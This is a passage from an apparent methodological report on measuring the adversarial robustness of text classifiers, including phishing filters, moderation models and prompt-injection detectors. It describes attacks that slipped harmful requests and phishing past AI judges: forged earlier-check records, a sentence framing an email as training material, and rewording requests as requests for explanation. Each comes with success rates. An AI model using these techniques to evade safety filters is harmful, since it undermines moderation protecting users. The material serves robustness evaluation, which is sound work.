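The strength of an adaptive attack depends partly on the attacker's access. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients. A network represents each word by a vector *e*, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to *e* raises the loss fastest, so the effect of replacing the word with one whose vector is *e*′ is roughly

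(e′ − e) · ∇L.

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement of every word. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack of this kind on fine-tuned language models. The attack picks an influential word, discards candidates whose vectors are too different from the original's, makes the replacement that moves the text furthest along the gradient, and repeats. The estimates can be wrong because replacing a word is a large change rather than a small step, but they help the attacker choose which replacements to try.

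An attacker who sees only probabilities has to submit each changed text to learn its effect. In an invented example, ten words in the mailbox email each have one permitted synonym. Replacing "suspended" lowers the probability of phishing from 0.92 to 0.71, replacing "verify" lowers it to 0.74, and the other eight replacements don't change it. Replacing both words lowers it to 0.38, which changes the label. The attacker needs ten queries to try each synonym and an eleventh to test the best two together.

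If the attacker sees only labels, the filter returns "phishing" for all ten single replacements, and the attacker must try pairs blindly. There are 45 pairs, so the search may take up to 55 queries. Against the same filter and with the same budget of 20 queries, an attacker who sees probabilities always succeeds, while one who sees only labels has 10 queries left to try the 45 pairs and a 22% chance of success.

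Li and colleagues tried both kinds of feedback in a much smaller search, which added phrases from a pool of nine to harmful requests and made at most eight queries per request. Against Jev, the search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with probabilities as feedback and on 4 with only the final decision. Against the language model GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 of 50 with probabilities and 14 with only the decision. Probabilities also reduced the median number of queries in successful searches against Jev from six to four. Probabilities can do little to guide a search this short, so I wouldn't conclude from these results that revealing them is harmless.

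### Why a failed attack proves little

A model's true robust accuracy, *R*, is the share of items it labels correctly under every change the rules allow. An experiment measures only R_A, the share it labels correctly under the changes that attack *A* happened to find. Since an attack can miss a weakness but can't invent one,

R ≤ R_A.

Every measured score is therefore an upper limit, and the true value may be much lower. Two models that score 80% and 60% could have true values of 30% and 55%. The gap between measured and true values is likely to be largest when the attack had no access to the model.

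In *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark of typed decision models, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They used Jev's answers to guide searches for small edits, then sent the finished texts to five other models. The strongest method, Charmer, which inserts, deletes and substitutes single characters, succeeded on 93.1% of texts against Jev and on 12.9% to 28.2% against the others. Charmer made an average of 5,756 queries to Jev for each text and none to the other models, so the gap doesn't show that Jev is several times as fragile.

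Attacks built using gradients can still fail to transfer to other models. Lan and colleagues also altered the pixels of 160 images, using the gradients of three vision models together. The altered images fooled those three models 56% to 65% of the time, but fooled seven of the ten other models tested less than 10% of the time. Those seven models may be robust, but only a new search for attacks against them could give good evidence of that.

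Even when an attack uses the same search method and has full access to each model, it may not be equally strong against all of them. On film reviews, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded 66% of the time against a T5 model with 11 billion parameters and 23% of the time against an OPT model with 125 million. With only one attack method, we can't tell whether OPT is much more robust or its gradients are less useful for finding its weak points.

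### What worked for images

Researchers who study image classifiers largely agreed on a standard attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. RobustBench, a public benchmark, compares models using AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that need no tuning by the tester. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the best robust accuracy on the benchmark rose from 44% to 71% in about six years.

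AutoAttack applies the same search procedure and the same limit on changes to every model, but generates altered images separately for each one. It suits image classifiers because they all take pixels as input, and the attack can usually compute gradients with respect to those pixels.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has lost most of these advantages. Success is hard to define when the attacker wants "harmful" text. Researchers almost always let attackers submit any input, so there is no common limit. Text is made of discrete symbols, which makes gradients less useful, and people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Many influential models are also closed, and their developers update them without announcing it, so researchers who repeat a test may unknowingly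 use a different model.

Classification avoids some of these problems because a wrong label is enough to show that an attack worked. Rando and colleagues recommend working on formal, well-defined sub-problems. Classifying emails under a stated limit on the attacker's edits is one such problem.

Even with equal budgets, the difficulty of searching for attacks probably affects the two kinds of classifier unequally. Sorting a linear model's weights is enough to find its weaknesses, while a language model may have weaknesses that only a clever human would think to exploit, such as its response to a plausible story. An automated search may therefore come close to the worst case for the linear model but fall far short of it for the language model. If so, the comparison will overstate the language model's relative robustness.

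### One payload for eight systems

An October 2026 study by Li and colleagues used the same text across systems for most of its attacks. It tested Jev, five prompted language models (two from the GPT family and three from the GLM family) and two purpose-built safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The four tasks were to moderate requests, detect instructions hidden in a tool's output, choose between the user's task and an attacker's, and label emails as phishing or legitimate.

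Most conditions had 100 cases. For each case, a program generated one payload (the content under the attacker's control) and delivered it to each system in that system's own format. The systems ran in their default configurations, without extra defences. Of the single-label safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 could be tested only on the hidden-instruction and phishing tasks, and Prompt Guard 2 only on the hidden-instruction task. An attack succeeded if a system let through a harmful case that it had flagged before the attack.

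On moderation, the attacks rarely got flagged requests past Jev. Several attacks added forged records of an earlier check clearing the content. These got none of the flagged requests past Jev and up to 9% past GPT-6 Astra. The most effective attack reworded the request to ask for a general explanation of why somebody might do such a thing. It got 9% of flagged requests past Jev, 15% to 28% past the GLM models, and 54% and 56% past the GPT models. However, passing the reworded request is not necessarily a mistake.

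Forged records worked on phishing, where Jev had caught fewer emails than the GLM models even before the attacks. One got 19% of flagged emails past Jev, another 24%, and the two together 29%. The combination succeeded 28% and 33% of the time against the GPT models and only 8% to 11% against the GLM models. Forgeries that stated a verdict on the email did much better than those that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, which got 3% to 5% past Jev.

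Adding a sentence that presented the email as training material had the largest effect on Llama Guard 3, which then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, or about 32 of 52. With the same sentence added, Jev missed none, and the language models missed between 0% and 28%. A similar sentence in the hidden-instruction task had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, which went from flagging about two-thirds of the attacks to flagging all of them.

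Llama Guard 3's failure isn't evidence about traditional phishing filters, because Meta trained that model to sort content into general safety categories, and the study had no classifier trained on labelled phishing emails.

The six general models rarely failed on the two remaining tasks. Each detected at least 95% of hidden instructions, and none chose the attacker's task more than 1% of the time in the main routing test.

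Li and colleagues suggest that Jev is robust when it has a clear rule to check, as in moderation, and more vulnerable when it must weigh a whole message. That may be right, but the two tests also had different pass criteria. A request passed moderation only if the probabilities of all four hazards were below 0.35, while an email passed if the probability of phishing was below 0.5. An attack on the phishing task therefore had fewer probabilities to lower and didn't have to lower them as far. Asking several questions about phishing and using the 0.35 threshold would help separate these explanations.

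### Does the difference come from the judge?

Li and colleagues write that they hold the input, policy and metrics fixed so that "any difference we measure comes from the judge", meaning the system that makes the decision. The argument has three premises:

1. Every system received the same payload.
2. The same policy turned every system's output into a decision.
3. Nothing else that could affect the result differed between the systems.

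If all three hold, the difference must come from the judge. To conclude that one judge is more robust than another, we must also assume that the attacks suited all the judges equally well.

The attacker's content was the same for Jev and the language models, but the wrappers differed. Jev received the forged records as real data fields, while the language models received them as tagged text. A forged verdict might be more convincing in one form than in the other.

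Lan and colleagues have evidence that such differences matter. When they moved texts edited to fool Jev in multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, the success rate fell from 28.7% to 20.3%. Moving texts prepared for yes-or-no questions into multiple-choice questions lowered it from 18.3% to 13.4%. The model and the attacked text stayed the same, so the change in format accounts for both drops. In Li and colleagues' study, then, "the judge" has to mean the model together with its wrapper and question format. Their comparison can help someone choose between complete systems, but it doesn't show that returning typed answers makes a model more robust than generating text.

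Testing every system with the same text can also mislead if the text isn't the intended attack. In Li and colleagues' first test of attacks in Chinese, the model used to translate the requests silently refused 43% of them. The language models then looked much weaker than Jev, with attacks succeeding 23% to 38% of the time against them and 8% against Jev. The gap disappeared once every request was properly translated.

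The policy applies the same thresholds to Jev and the language models, but they produced their probabilities differently. Jev returned probabilities from inside the model. The service the researchers used to access the language models did not return token probabilities, so those models had to write a probability in each answer. The two methods can produce different labels, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that written probabilities may understate the language models' robustness.

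The weakest assumption is that the attacks suit Jev and the safety classifiers equally well. Of the 13 attack families, nine targeted Jev's interface and none specifically targeted the safety classifiers. But most of the phrases in the adaptive search came from attacks that had already worked on language models, which favours Jev. Nobody knows whether these opposing biases cancel out.

Knowing which model an attack was designed for can make a result more informative. The researchers designed the combined forgery after seeing which forgeries worked on Jev, so it was partly adapted to Jev before they used it on the other models. It still did about as well against the GPT models. An attack adapted to them would probably do better, so the near-tie, if anything, understates their vulnerability. Likewise, Llama Guard 3 lost 62% of its detections to a stock sentence, so 62% is a low estimate of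 what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Attacks selected because they worked

Lan and colleagues instead selected their shared attacks from a pool of 10,093 edited texts, all prepared against Jev, and 9,716 texts with injected instructions, which tell the model to choose a particular wrong answer. After checks meant to remove edits that changed the right answer, they favoured attacks that fooled more of the six models used for selection, while keeping a balance of tasks. The final set had 141 edited texts and 374 injections. They ran it on 30 models, 24 of which had played no part in the selection.

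The held-out models are essential because choosing attacks that fool particular models makes those models look weaker than they are. Suppose models A, B and C are equally robust, and each fails on an independent random 20% of 1,000 attacks. If a researcher keeps every attack that fools A or B, 360 remain. A and B each fail on 200 of these (56%), while C fails on 72 (20%). Keeping only the attacks that fool both A and B would leave 40, on which A and B each have a failure rate of 100% and C has a rate of 20%. Real models often share weaknesses, which would raise C's rate, but the bias against A and B remains.

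The same pattern appears in the published accuracies. On average, the six selection models were 41 percentage points less accurate on the 141 edited texts than on the originals, while the 24 held-out models were 19 points less accurate. Five of the six selection models lost more accuracy than any held-out model. The searches had also used Jev to find the edits, which put it at a further disadvantage, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 27.0%. Without Jev, the selection models still lost 35 points on average.

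Selection may not explain the whole gap. The selection models averaged 88% accuracy on the original texts, compared with 79% for the others, so they had more accuracy to lose. Part of that advantage may also come from the selection, because an attack counted as fooling a model only if the model had answered the original correctly.

All 24 held-out models lost accuracy on the edited texts, which supports Lan and colleagues' claim that the attacks expose weaknesses in models other than those used to choose them. Ranking all 30 models by these results would be unfair. Ranking only the held-out models is fairer, although some are related to the selection models. Kev-27B, for example, comes from the same developer as the selection model Kev-9B.

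### Rankings that change with the task and the attack

The results before selection allow a closer comparison of the six models. The table gives their attack success rates for spam detection in text messages, the task most like phishing. Each rate is based on at most 50 messages that the model had labelled correctly, and an attack succeeded if any version of the message fooled the model.

| Model | Edited text | Injected instructions |
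|---|---|---|
| Jev | 64.6% | 41.7% |
| Kev-9B | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| AutoTrust | 16.3% | 44.9% |
| OpenJEV | 10.2% | 100% |
| Bosun | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| Liquid D1 | 16.7% | 20.8% |

OpenJEV was the hardest model to fool with edited text but the easiest to fool with injected instructions. Jev's high rate for edited text comes from an adaptive attack, while the other five rates in that column come from a transferred attack. The injections followed four fixed templates prepared without feedback from any model, so no model had the disadvantage of facing an adaptive attack. The injections appeared in two places, the message and the developer's own question, but a spammer could write only the message.

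How well the transferred edits work also depends on the task. On yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains injected instructions, they fooled OpenJEV 36% of the time, more often than any other model except Jev. On general-knowledge questions in the same format, they fooled it 13.5% of the time, less often than any other model.

Among the 30 models in the final test, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest attack success rate for edited text, 11.4%, but injected instructions steered it to the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. It also answered only about half of the original questions correctly without an attack, so its low success rate for edited text is little evidence that it is useful.

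These results cover only decision models. The benchmark has no word-count model and no encoder fine-tuned on each task, so it can't show whether traditional classifiers withstand these attacks better.

### Reporting a shared and an adaptive attack together

A fairer comparison would start with one set of phishing emails and report two results for each system.

For the shared attack, the researcher uses several source models, including a linear model, an encoder and a language model, to prepare altered versions of each email, and leaves those models out of the comparison. The researcher keeps every version that respects the edit limit and for which the original label is still correct, whether or not it fooled any model. All systems receive the same versions, and the researcher reports the results separately for each source model so readers can see whether a system is weak mainly against attacks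 prepared with models similar to it.

For the adaptive attack, the researcher runs a new search against each system with the same edit limit and query budget. Each search tries the shared versions of an email first, and those queries count toward the budget. This keeps the adaptive attack from looking weaker than the shared one just because the search missed a known attack. Each search also needs edits that suit its target, such as misspellings for a word-count model and misleading context for a language model. The researcher should spend equal time developing these edits for each system, using spare emails.

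The comparison needs two runs because systems differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. In the first, every system returns only its label, so the attacker sees the same kind of output from each. In the second, each system returns whatever its real interface provides. Attacks that use gradients belong in a separate row of the results table, because only some models allow them.

Invented results for 200 phishing emails might look like this:

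| Phishing emails caught, out of 200 | Encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 190 | 184 |
| Shared attack | 150 | 120 |
| Adaptive attack, labels only | 60 | 90 |
| Adaptive attack, real interface | 30 | 90 |

The encoder does better than the language model against the shared attack but worse against a search. Half of the emails that the encoder still catches in the labels-only run get through when it also reveals its probabilities, which the provider could prevent by hiding the probabilities. The language model's real interface returns only a label, so its last two results are the same. Based on these results, a provider might reasonably choose the encoder if criminals can't query its filter, but a provider that lets anybody open an account and send test emails has more reason to choose the language model.

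If the researcher publishes the attacked texts, others can later add a new model to the shared row with little work. The adaptive rows require a new search for every model, and another whenever a vendor changes a model already in the table.

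## What counts as a successful attack

Two studies can run the same attack on the same models and rank the models in opposite order because they count successes differently. The count depends on which items go into the total, whether the edit changes the right answer, and where each model's threshold is set.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose a model labels *C* of *N* emails correctly before an attack, and the attack turns *S* of those *C* into errors. Then

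attack success rate = S / C

robust accuracy = (C − S) / N.

The success rate ignores emails that the model got wrong from the start, while robust accuracy counts them as failures. In this invented example, the two measures disagree about which model is better:

| Out of 100 emails | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 75 |
| Turned into errors | 38 | 25 |
| Still correct | 57 | 50 |
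| Attack success rate | 38/95 = 40% | 25/75 = 33% |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 50% |

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Model A loses a larger share of its correct answers under attack, but its clean accuracy is so much higher that its robust accuracy is still higher too.

The same thing happened in the final test by Lan and colleagues. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest attack success rate for edited text among 30 models, but it labelled only 46.8% of the edited texts correctly, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's decision model.

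When every model receives the same prepared texts, an edit can also correct a model's wrong answer. GLiNER was right on 70 of the 141 original texts, and the edits turned eight of those answers into errors, leaving 62. But it was right on 66 of the edited texts, so four edits must have corrected a wrong answer. For a phishing filter, the stricter count of 62 is more appropriate, because an attacker whose original email already gets through has no reason to edit it.

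A mail administrator who wants to know how much phishing a filter will stop needs robust accuracy, calculated on phishing emails. The attack success rate can mislead, since it is 0% for a filter that catches only one phishing email in 100 and still catches that one under attack. The success rate is more useful for measuring the errors an attack adds, such as when comparing two attacks on one model. Robust accuracy alone can't show this, because a model that scores 50% under attack may have scored 50% before it. If a study reports clean accuracy and either of the other two measures, readers can calculate the third.

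### Items that both models got right

The two success rates in the example come from different sets of emails. Model A's 95 include many that model B missed. These are probably harder, and model A may have only just got them right. Suppose the results break down as follows:

| Emails | Number | Model A's answers turned into errors | Model B's answers turned into errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right before the attack | 72 | 18 | 24 |
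| Only model A right | 23 | 20 | – |
| Only model B right | 3 | – | 1 |
| Neither right | 2 | – | – |

On the 72 emails that both models got right, the attack succeeds 25% of the time against A and 33% against B. The attack's higher overall success rate against A therefore comes entirely from emails that B never caught.

Restricting the comparison to shared items removes the difference in difficulty, but it also discards the emails on which the models differ most. The remaining emails tend to be easy, and each added model shrinks the set. Including a model that is right only half the time would remove at least half the emails and change the results for every other model. The restricted rate is therefore best reported alongside robust accuracy on the full set.

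Even without a restricted rate, readers can sometimes tell the direction of the bias. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate against each system using only the phishing emails it had flagged before the attack, which were 62 of 100 for Jev and 81 for GLM-5.1. The additional emails that GLM-5.1 caught were probably harder to detect, which would tend to raise the attack success rate against it. The combined forgery still succeeded less often against the GLM models than against Jev, so this bias can't explain their advantage.

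### A success rate of zero

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT, RoBERTa-Base and Flan-T5 with TextFooler and another word-replacement program, BERTAttack. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a success rate of (48 − 3)/48, or 93.75%. The success rate was 0% against RoBERTa-Base and Flan-T5, which Gidatkar and colleagues describe as remarkably resilient.

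This would be a very large difference between similar models, since RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT. In the study by Vitorino and colleagues, replacement words suggested by a language model fooled all five fine-tuned encoders, including RoBERTa, on at least 80% of reviews. Other attacks succeeded 66% and 69% of the time against classifiers built on T5. Those studies used different data and settings, so they don't refute a result of zero, but they give good reason to check several things before treating it as a difference in robustness.

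First, BERT's starting accuracy of 48% is no better than guessing if the task has two equally common labels. In that case, the label layer may never have been trained, or its outputs may be matched to the wrong labels. An untrained model often gives the labels nearly equal scores, so a trivial edit can change its answer. If the task has five labels, 48% could be a reasonable result.

The other two models' predictions matter just as much. A model that answers "positive" to every review is right half the time on a balanced set, and no edit can change its answer. Attacks on it therefore have a 0% success rate and leave its accuracy unchanged. Counting how often each model chose each label would reveal this behavior.

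Evaluators also need to confirm that the attack ran properly. TextFooler needs confidence scores, but Flan-T5 generates text, so the test harness has to derive scores from the model. If those scores are the same for every input, the search has nothing to guide it. If a script assigns a default label to replies it can't parse, the label may never change. The number of texts attacked, the number of queries and some examples of failed attempts would show whether the search was working.

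A simple control is to remove the limit on similarity and let the program replace any word with any other. A model that uses the text should then change its answer on many items. If the success rate stays at zero, probably either the model gives the same answer to every item or the harness has a fault.

The test may also have used only 100 texts, which would fit the three BERT figures if 48 were classified correctly before the attack and 45 of those were turned into errors. With so few texts, an attack with a true success rate of several percent could still show a rate of zero. If the result passes all these checks, it shows that RoBERTa-Base and Flan-T5 resisted these two attacks under the same limits, though a different attack might still succeed.

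### Edits that change the right answer

An edit that changes a filter's label counts as a successful attack only if the original label is still correct after the edit. Suppose an attacker's program changes "Verify your password within 24 hours" to "Protect your password within 24 hours", and the filter changes its label from phishing to legitimate. A test harness that only compares the two labels records a success, but the email no longer asks for a password, so the new label may well be right.

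Lan and colleagues measured how much this affects the results. They gave each edited text to two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without showing them the original answer. An attack passed the check only if both models gave that answer. The table shows the share of items on which at least one edited version succeeded, before and after the check. Both columns use the same denominator.

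| Model | All successes | Successes that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check lowered the success rates by between 42% and 74%, and it also changed the ranking. Bosun had the lowest rate before the check and the second highest after it. (Jev's rates are high partly because the researchers prepared all the edits against it.)

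The effect was especially large on tasks where one word can determine the answer. When the task was to choose the relevant passage and the passages differed by a negation, the success rate against Jev fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. The ranking of the attacks can also change. On judgments about a robot arm, TextFooler's success rate against Jev fell from 80.8% to 3.8%, while that of DeepWordBug, which makes small spelling changes, fell only from 48.7% to 33.3%.

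The check wrongly rejects a successful attack if the edit preserves the meaning but fools either of the two outside models. This favours any classifier that shares their weaknesses, which could be a problem when one side of a comparison is a similar language model. The check can also miss an edit that changes a public test question, because an outside model might recognise the original question and still give its answer. For their final benchmark, Lan and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the meaning of the original and edited texts, and a person made the final decision on every edited text. In a phishing study, people could label the edited emails without knowing which ones had been edited.

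Sometimes people can't decide on a label until someone clarifies the question. Li and colleagues split the sentence used in their most effective moderation attack into two parts, a request to explain only why somebody might do such a thing and a stated teaching purpose, and tested each alone. Against the language models, the request succeeded 32% to 57% of the time and the teaching purpose at most 6% of the time. Neither part worked against Jev.

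Li and colleagues think this happens because the systems judge different things. Jev appears to score the harmful request inside the message, while the language models score the answer that the message asks for. If the policy is to block harmful answers, letting the message through may be correct. The researchers did not record how an assistant would have replied, so we can't tell how many of these successful attacks were real classifier failures.

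### New facts and reframing

Added text can also change the right answer. Suppose someone adds the note "The recipient requested this reset by phone this morning" to the mailbox email. If the note is true, the email may be legitimate. The sentence "A 24-hour deadline is normal for a security notice" adds no fact about this email, only another way to interpret it.

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) uses this distinction as the basis for an attack on typed decision models. The paper treats the correct decision as the result of applying a fixed rule, set by the question, to the facts of the case. If an added comment changes neither the rule nor the facts, the correct decision stays the same. If the model's decision was right before the comment and changes after it, the new decision must be wrong, so nobody has to judge it separately.

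Many successes of earlier attacks don't meet this condition. An independent check of the 125 successes of an attack called JevOut found new facts in 99 of them, so the changed decisions in those cases may have been correct.

In the attack by Wang and colleagues, one language model writes comments that reinterpret the facts, and another checks them without seeing the correct answer. The checker rejects any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, changes the question, orders a particular answer or claims authority. With up to 10 comments and 100 queries per item, the attack changed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47% to 67% of those made by five other models. When successes that added facts were excluded, it succeeded against Jev 2.8 times as often as the strongest earlier attack. These models therefore still look vulnerable when labels are required to stay valid.

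The distinction is harder to apply to email, because Wang and colleagues assume a trusted record to which outsiders add comments, while a phishing attacker writes the whole message. A forged field that marks the email as having passed a spam check adds a claim, but the claim is false and the email is still phishing. Their definition handles this by allowing only an authorised source to change the facts. For a phishing test, it's probably simpler to check whether the edited email would still lead the recipient to a fake login page or ask for the password.

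### Which change counts as success

Success must be defined more precisely when a system has more than two possible outcomes. In the moderation task of Li and colleagues, Jev could pass a request, send it for review, block it, or send it to a support path if it suggested self-harm. The request for an explanation, combined with the teaching purpose, changed Jev's treatment of 19 of the 79 harmful requests it had flagged. Twelve moved from block to review, and seven passed.

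The success rate is 24% if any more lenient outcome counts as a success and 9% if only a pass does. Jev's reported confidence in its severity rating was low for all seven requests that passed. If the operator sends every low-confidence decision to a person, none of the seven passes without human review, so the rate is 0%.

An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer. In one task from Lan and colleagues, which asks for a rating of a robot arm's situation, injected instructions changed 70.6% of Jev's correct ratings, but none to the rating the attacker requested. When a task has only two labels, there is only one wrong answer, so this distinction doesn't apply.

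Researchers who try several versions of each attack must also choose how to count successes. Lan and colleagues define one rate as the share of items on which at least one version succeeds, and another as the share of all versions that succeed. If 10 emails have 20 altered versions each, and exactly one version of each email gets through, the first rate is 100% and the second is 5%. The first rate is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the second is the chance that a randomly chosen version works.

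Finally, an attack may aim to cause false alarms. Li and colleagues took harmless requests and added a sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The GLM models refused to pass 9% to 12% of the requests without the sentence and 19% to 31% with it. An attacker could use this to fill a review queue with harmless messages. A success rate calculated only on harmful items would miss this attack.

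### Operating points

A classifier that returns probabilities needs a threshold to turn them into decisions. The threshold and the resulting detection and false-alarm rates make up the model's operating point. Lowering the threshold for phishing catches more phishing emails and usually makes them harder to disguise, because an attack has to reduce the probability further. It also flags more legitimate emails. A filter that flags every email can't miss an attack, so a detection rate under attack means little without the false-alarm rate.

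The same threshold can give different models different operating points. Delaunay tested decision models on 125 prompt attacks and 125 harmless queries. The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, was good at ranking attacks above harmless queries, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.933. But at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 12 of the 125 attacks because it scored most attacks below 0.5. It would have caught many more at a lower threshold.

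Li and colleagues found a more extreme case in Prompt Guard 2, which gave attacks a median score of 0.002. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught none of them. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold, the larger version of the model caught 64% of attacks.

They kept the threshold at 0.5 for the other systems on the phishing task. Before any attack, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails, the two GPT models 61% and 64%, and the three GLM models 77% to 81%. None of these six models flagged more than one of the 100 legitimate emails. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of phishing emails and flagged 10% of legitimate ones. The GLM models clearly did better at this threshold. But Jev had no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more phishing without many false alarms. That depends on how Jev scored the 38 phishing emails it missed. If most of them scored 0.4, a slightly lower threshold would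 catch them, but if they scored 0.02, Jev would probably have to flag many legitimate emails too.

On moderation, the detection rates were closer and the false-alarm rates differed more. Jev and GPT-6 Astra both flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. Jev also flagged 27 of 100 harmless ones, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 9 to 17 across the five language models. Jev's strong resistance to attacks on this task may therefore come partly from its stricter operating point. To test this, the researchers would need to repeat the attacks with GPT-6 Astra adjusted to flag 27% of harmless requests too.

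### Ordinary and difficult harmless items

A false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless items are in the test. The harmless requests in the moderation task came from a set designed to be hard to tell from harmful ones, so Jev's 27% doesn't mean it would flag 27% of an ordinary service's messages.

Delaunay divided his 125 harmless queries into 75 ordinary ones and 50 difficult ones. The difficult ones were legitimate questions about security or programming that contained words such as "password", "ignore" or "override". None of the models with at least four billion parameters flagged any of the 125 queries. Tev1-0.8B flagged only one, from the difficult group.

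That single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 2% on the difficult queries and 0.8% on the whole set. If only 1% of a service's harmless messages were difficult, and the model never flagged an ordinary one, the same 2% would give a combined rate of 0.02%. The combined rate so depends heavily on how many difficult items the researcher includes. For a phishing filter, the difficult set would contain real password-reset emails and bank security notices, which use much of the same vocabulary as phishing.

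### Matching the false-alarm rates

A comparison is fairer if the researcher sets the thresholds so that both models have the same false-alarm rate. In this invented example, the researcher tests two filters on 100 phishing emails, before and after an attack with fixed texts.

| Filter | Threshold | False alarms | Caught before the attack | Caught under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
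| A | 0.5 | 1% | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1% | 62 | 40 | 35% |
| B | 0.2 | 1% | 86 | 70 | 19% |

Filter A is better than filter B on all three measures of phishing detection when both use a threshold of 0.5. Changing only B's threshold, so that its false-alarm rate matches A's, makes B better on all three for the same emails.

When the attacked texts are fixed, a researcher who has saved the probabilities can recalculate the results for any threshold, but an adaptive attack has to run again when the threshold changes. For example, a search that stopped when the probability fell to 0.49 would count as a failure at a threshold of 0.2, even though a few more edits might have succeeded.

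Matching requires labelled legitimate emails, but no phishing emails or attacks. The legitimate emails should come from the same kind of traffic as the test set but must be separate from it, because choosing a threshold on the test emails makes the result look better than it is. Li and colleagues left the threshold at 0.5 because the only unattacked items they had were the ones they used to report their results.

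The number of legitimate emails needed to set the threshold depends on the target false-alarm rate. With 1,000 legitimate emails, a rate of 1% allows ten to be flagged, so the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. With 100, it allows only one, so the threshold depends on a single email's score. The labels on these emails count toward the label budget, and both models should have access to the same ones. The researcher should then measure both models' false-alarm rates again on the test set, because they may no longer match.

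Some models can't reach a chosen false-alarm rate exactly because they give many emails the same score, and a threshold must flag either all of those emails or none. Li and colleagues aimed for 1% with Prompt Guard 2 but got 4% to 5% for this reason. Jev's two-decimal probabilities could cause the same problem. A prompted language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so the researcher can measure its false-alarm rate and set the traditional classifier's threshold to match.

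## Cost per decision and cost of building the classifier

Two phishing filters with the same detection and false-alarm rates can still differ greatly in cost. Most of a traditional classifier's cost comes before it handles any email, because people have to label examples, train the model and check it. A prompted language model needs less preparation but usually costs more per email. A comparison that reports only the price per thousand emails therefore leaves out most of the traditional classifier's cost.

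The cost of building a classifier includes labels, training compute, the search for good settings or a good prompt, and staff time. The cost of running it includes tokens or rented hardware, and energy. Delay also matters if somebody is waiting for the answer.

### The break-even volume

Suppose a trained filter costs F_t to build and c_t per email, and a prompted one costs F_p to build and c_p per email. After *n* emails, their total costs are F_t + c_t × n and F_p + c_p × n. The two totals are equal when

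n = (F_t − F_p) / (c_p − c_t).

In a hypothetical example, a trained phishing filter costs $500 to build ($200 for labels, $10 for computation and $290 for staff time) and $0.00002 per email to run. A prompted filter costs nothing to build and $0.001 per email. The trained filter therefore saves $0.00098 per email and breaks even after 500 / 0.00098, or about 510,000 emails. An organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day reaches that volume in just over ten days, while one that receives 500 a day needs 2.8 years, and phishing will probably have changed by then. If the trained filter must be retrained every year for $500, it is cheaper only above about 1,400 emails a day.

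Developing a prompt is rarely free. If somebody spends $200 writing and testing one, the break-even volume falls to about 306,000 emails. The cost of labelling emails for the final test doesn't change the break-even volume, because both filters need them.

The break-even volume also depends heavily on the price of the prompted model. Šuppa and Kopčan report a median cost of $0.05 per 1,000 test items for Jev, or $0.00005 per item. At that price, the break-even volume against the same trained filter rises to 16.7 million emails, or 11 months of email for the larger organisation.

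The formula assumes that the filters are equally accurate. If they aren't, each filter's cost per email should also include the expected cost of its mistakes, which is its error rate times the cost of one mistake. If a mistake costs $0.10, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.001 per email, the same as the prompted filter's price per email.

### Four benchmarks at January 2026 prices

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each language model classified the texts once without examples and once with a few fixed examples in the prompt. The four public datasets contain film reviews (IMDB) and single sentences from reviews (SST-2) labelled by sentiment, news articles labelled by topic (AG News), and encyclopedia entries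 labelled by type (DBPedia).

The encoders ran on Google's Cloud Run, which rents out processors by the second. Valdes Gonzalez calculated their cost by multiplying the median delay by the price of two processors and two gibibytes of memory, $53 per million seconds. For the language models, he multiplied the input and output tokens by the vendors' prices on 22 January 2026. GPT-4o, for example, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An IMDB review with instructions averaged 333 input tokens and the answer took one, so a million reviews cost $843, almost all of it for input tokens.

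The table shows the most accurate encoder and the most accurate prompted setup on each dataset, plus GPT-4o on IMDB.

| Dataset | System | Macro F1 | Median delay | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 94.84 | 622 ms | $33 |
| IMDB | GPT-4o, no examples | 96.11 | 345 ms | $843 |
| IMDB | Claude, with examples | 96.48 | 1,315 ms | $2,120 |
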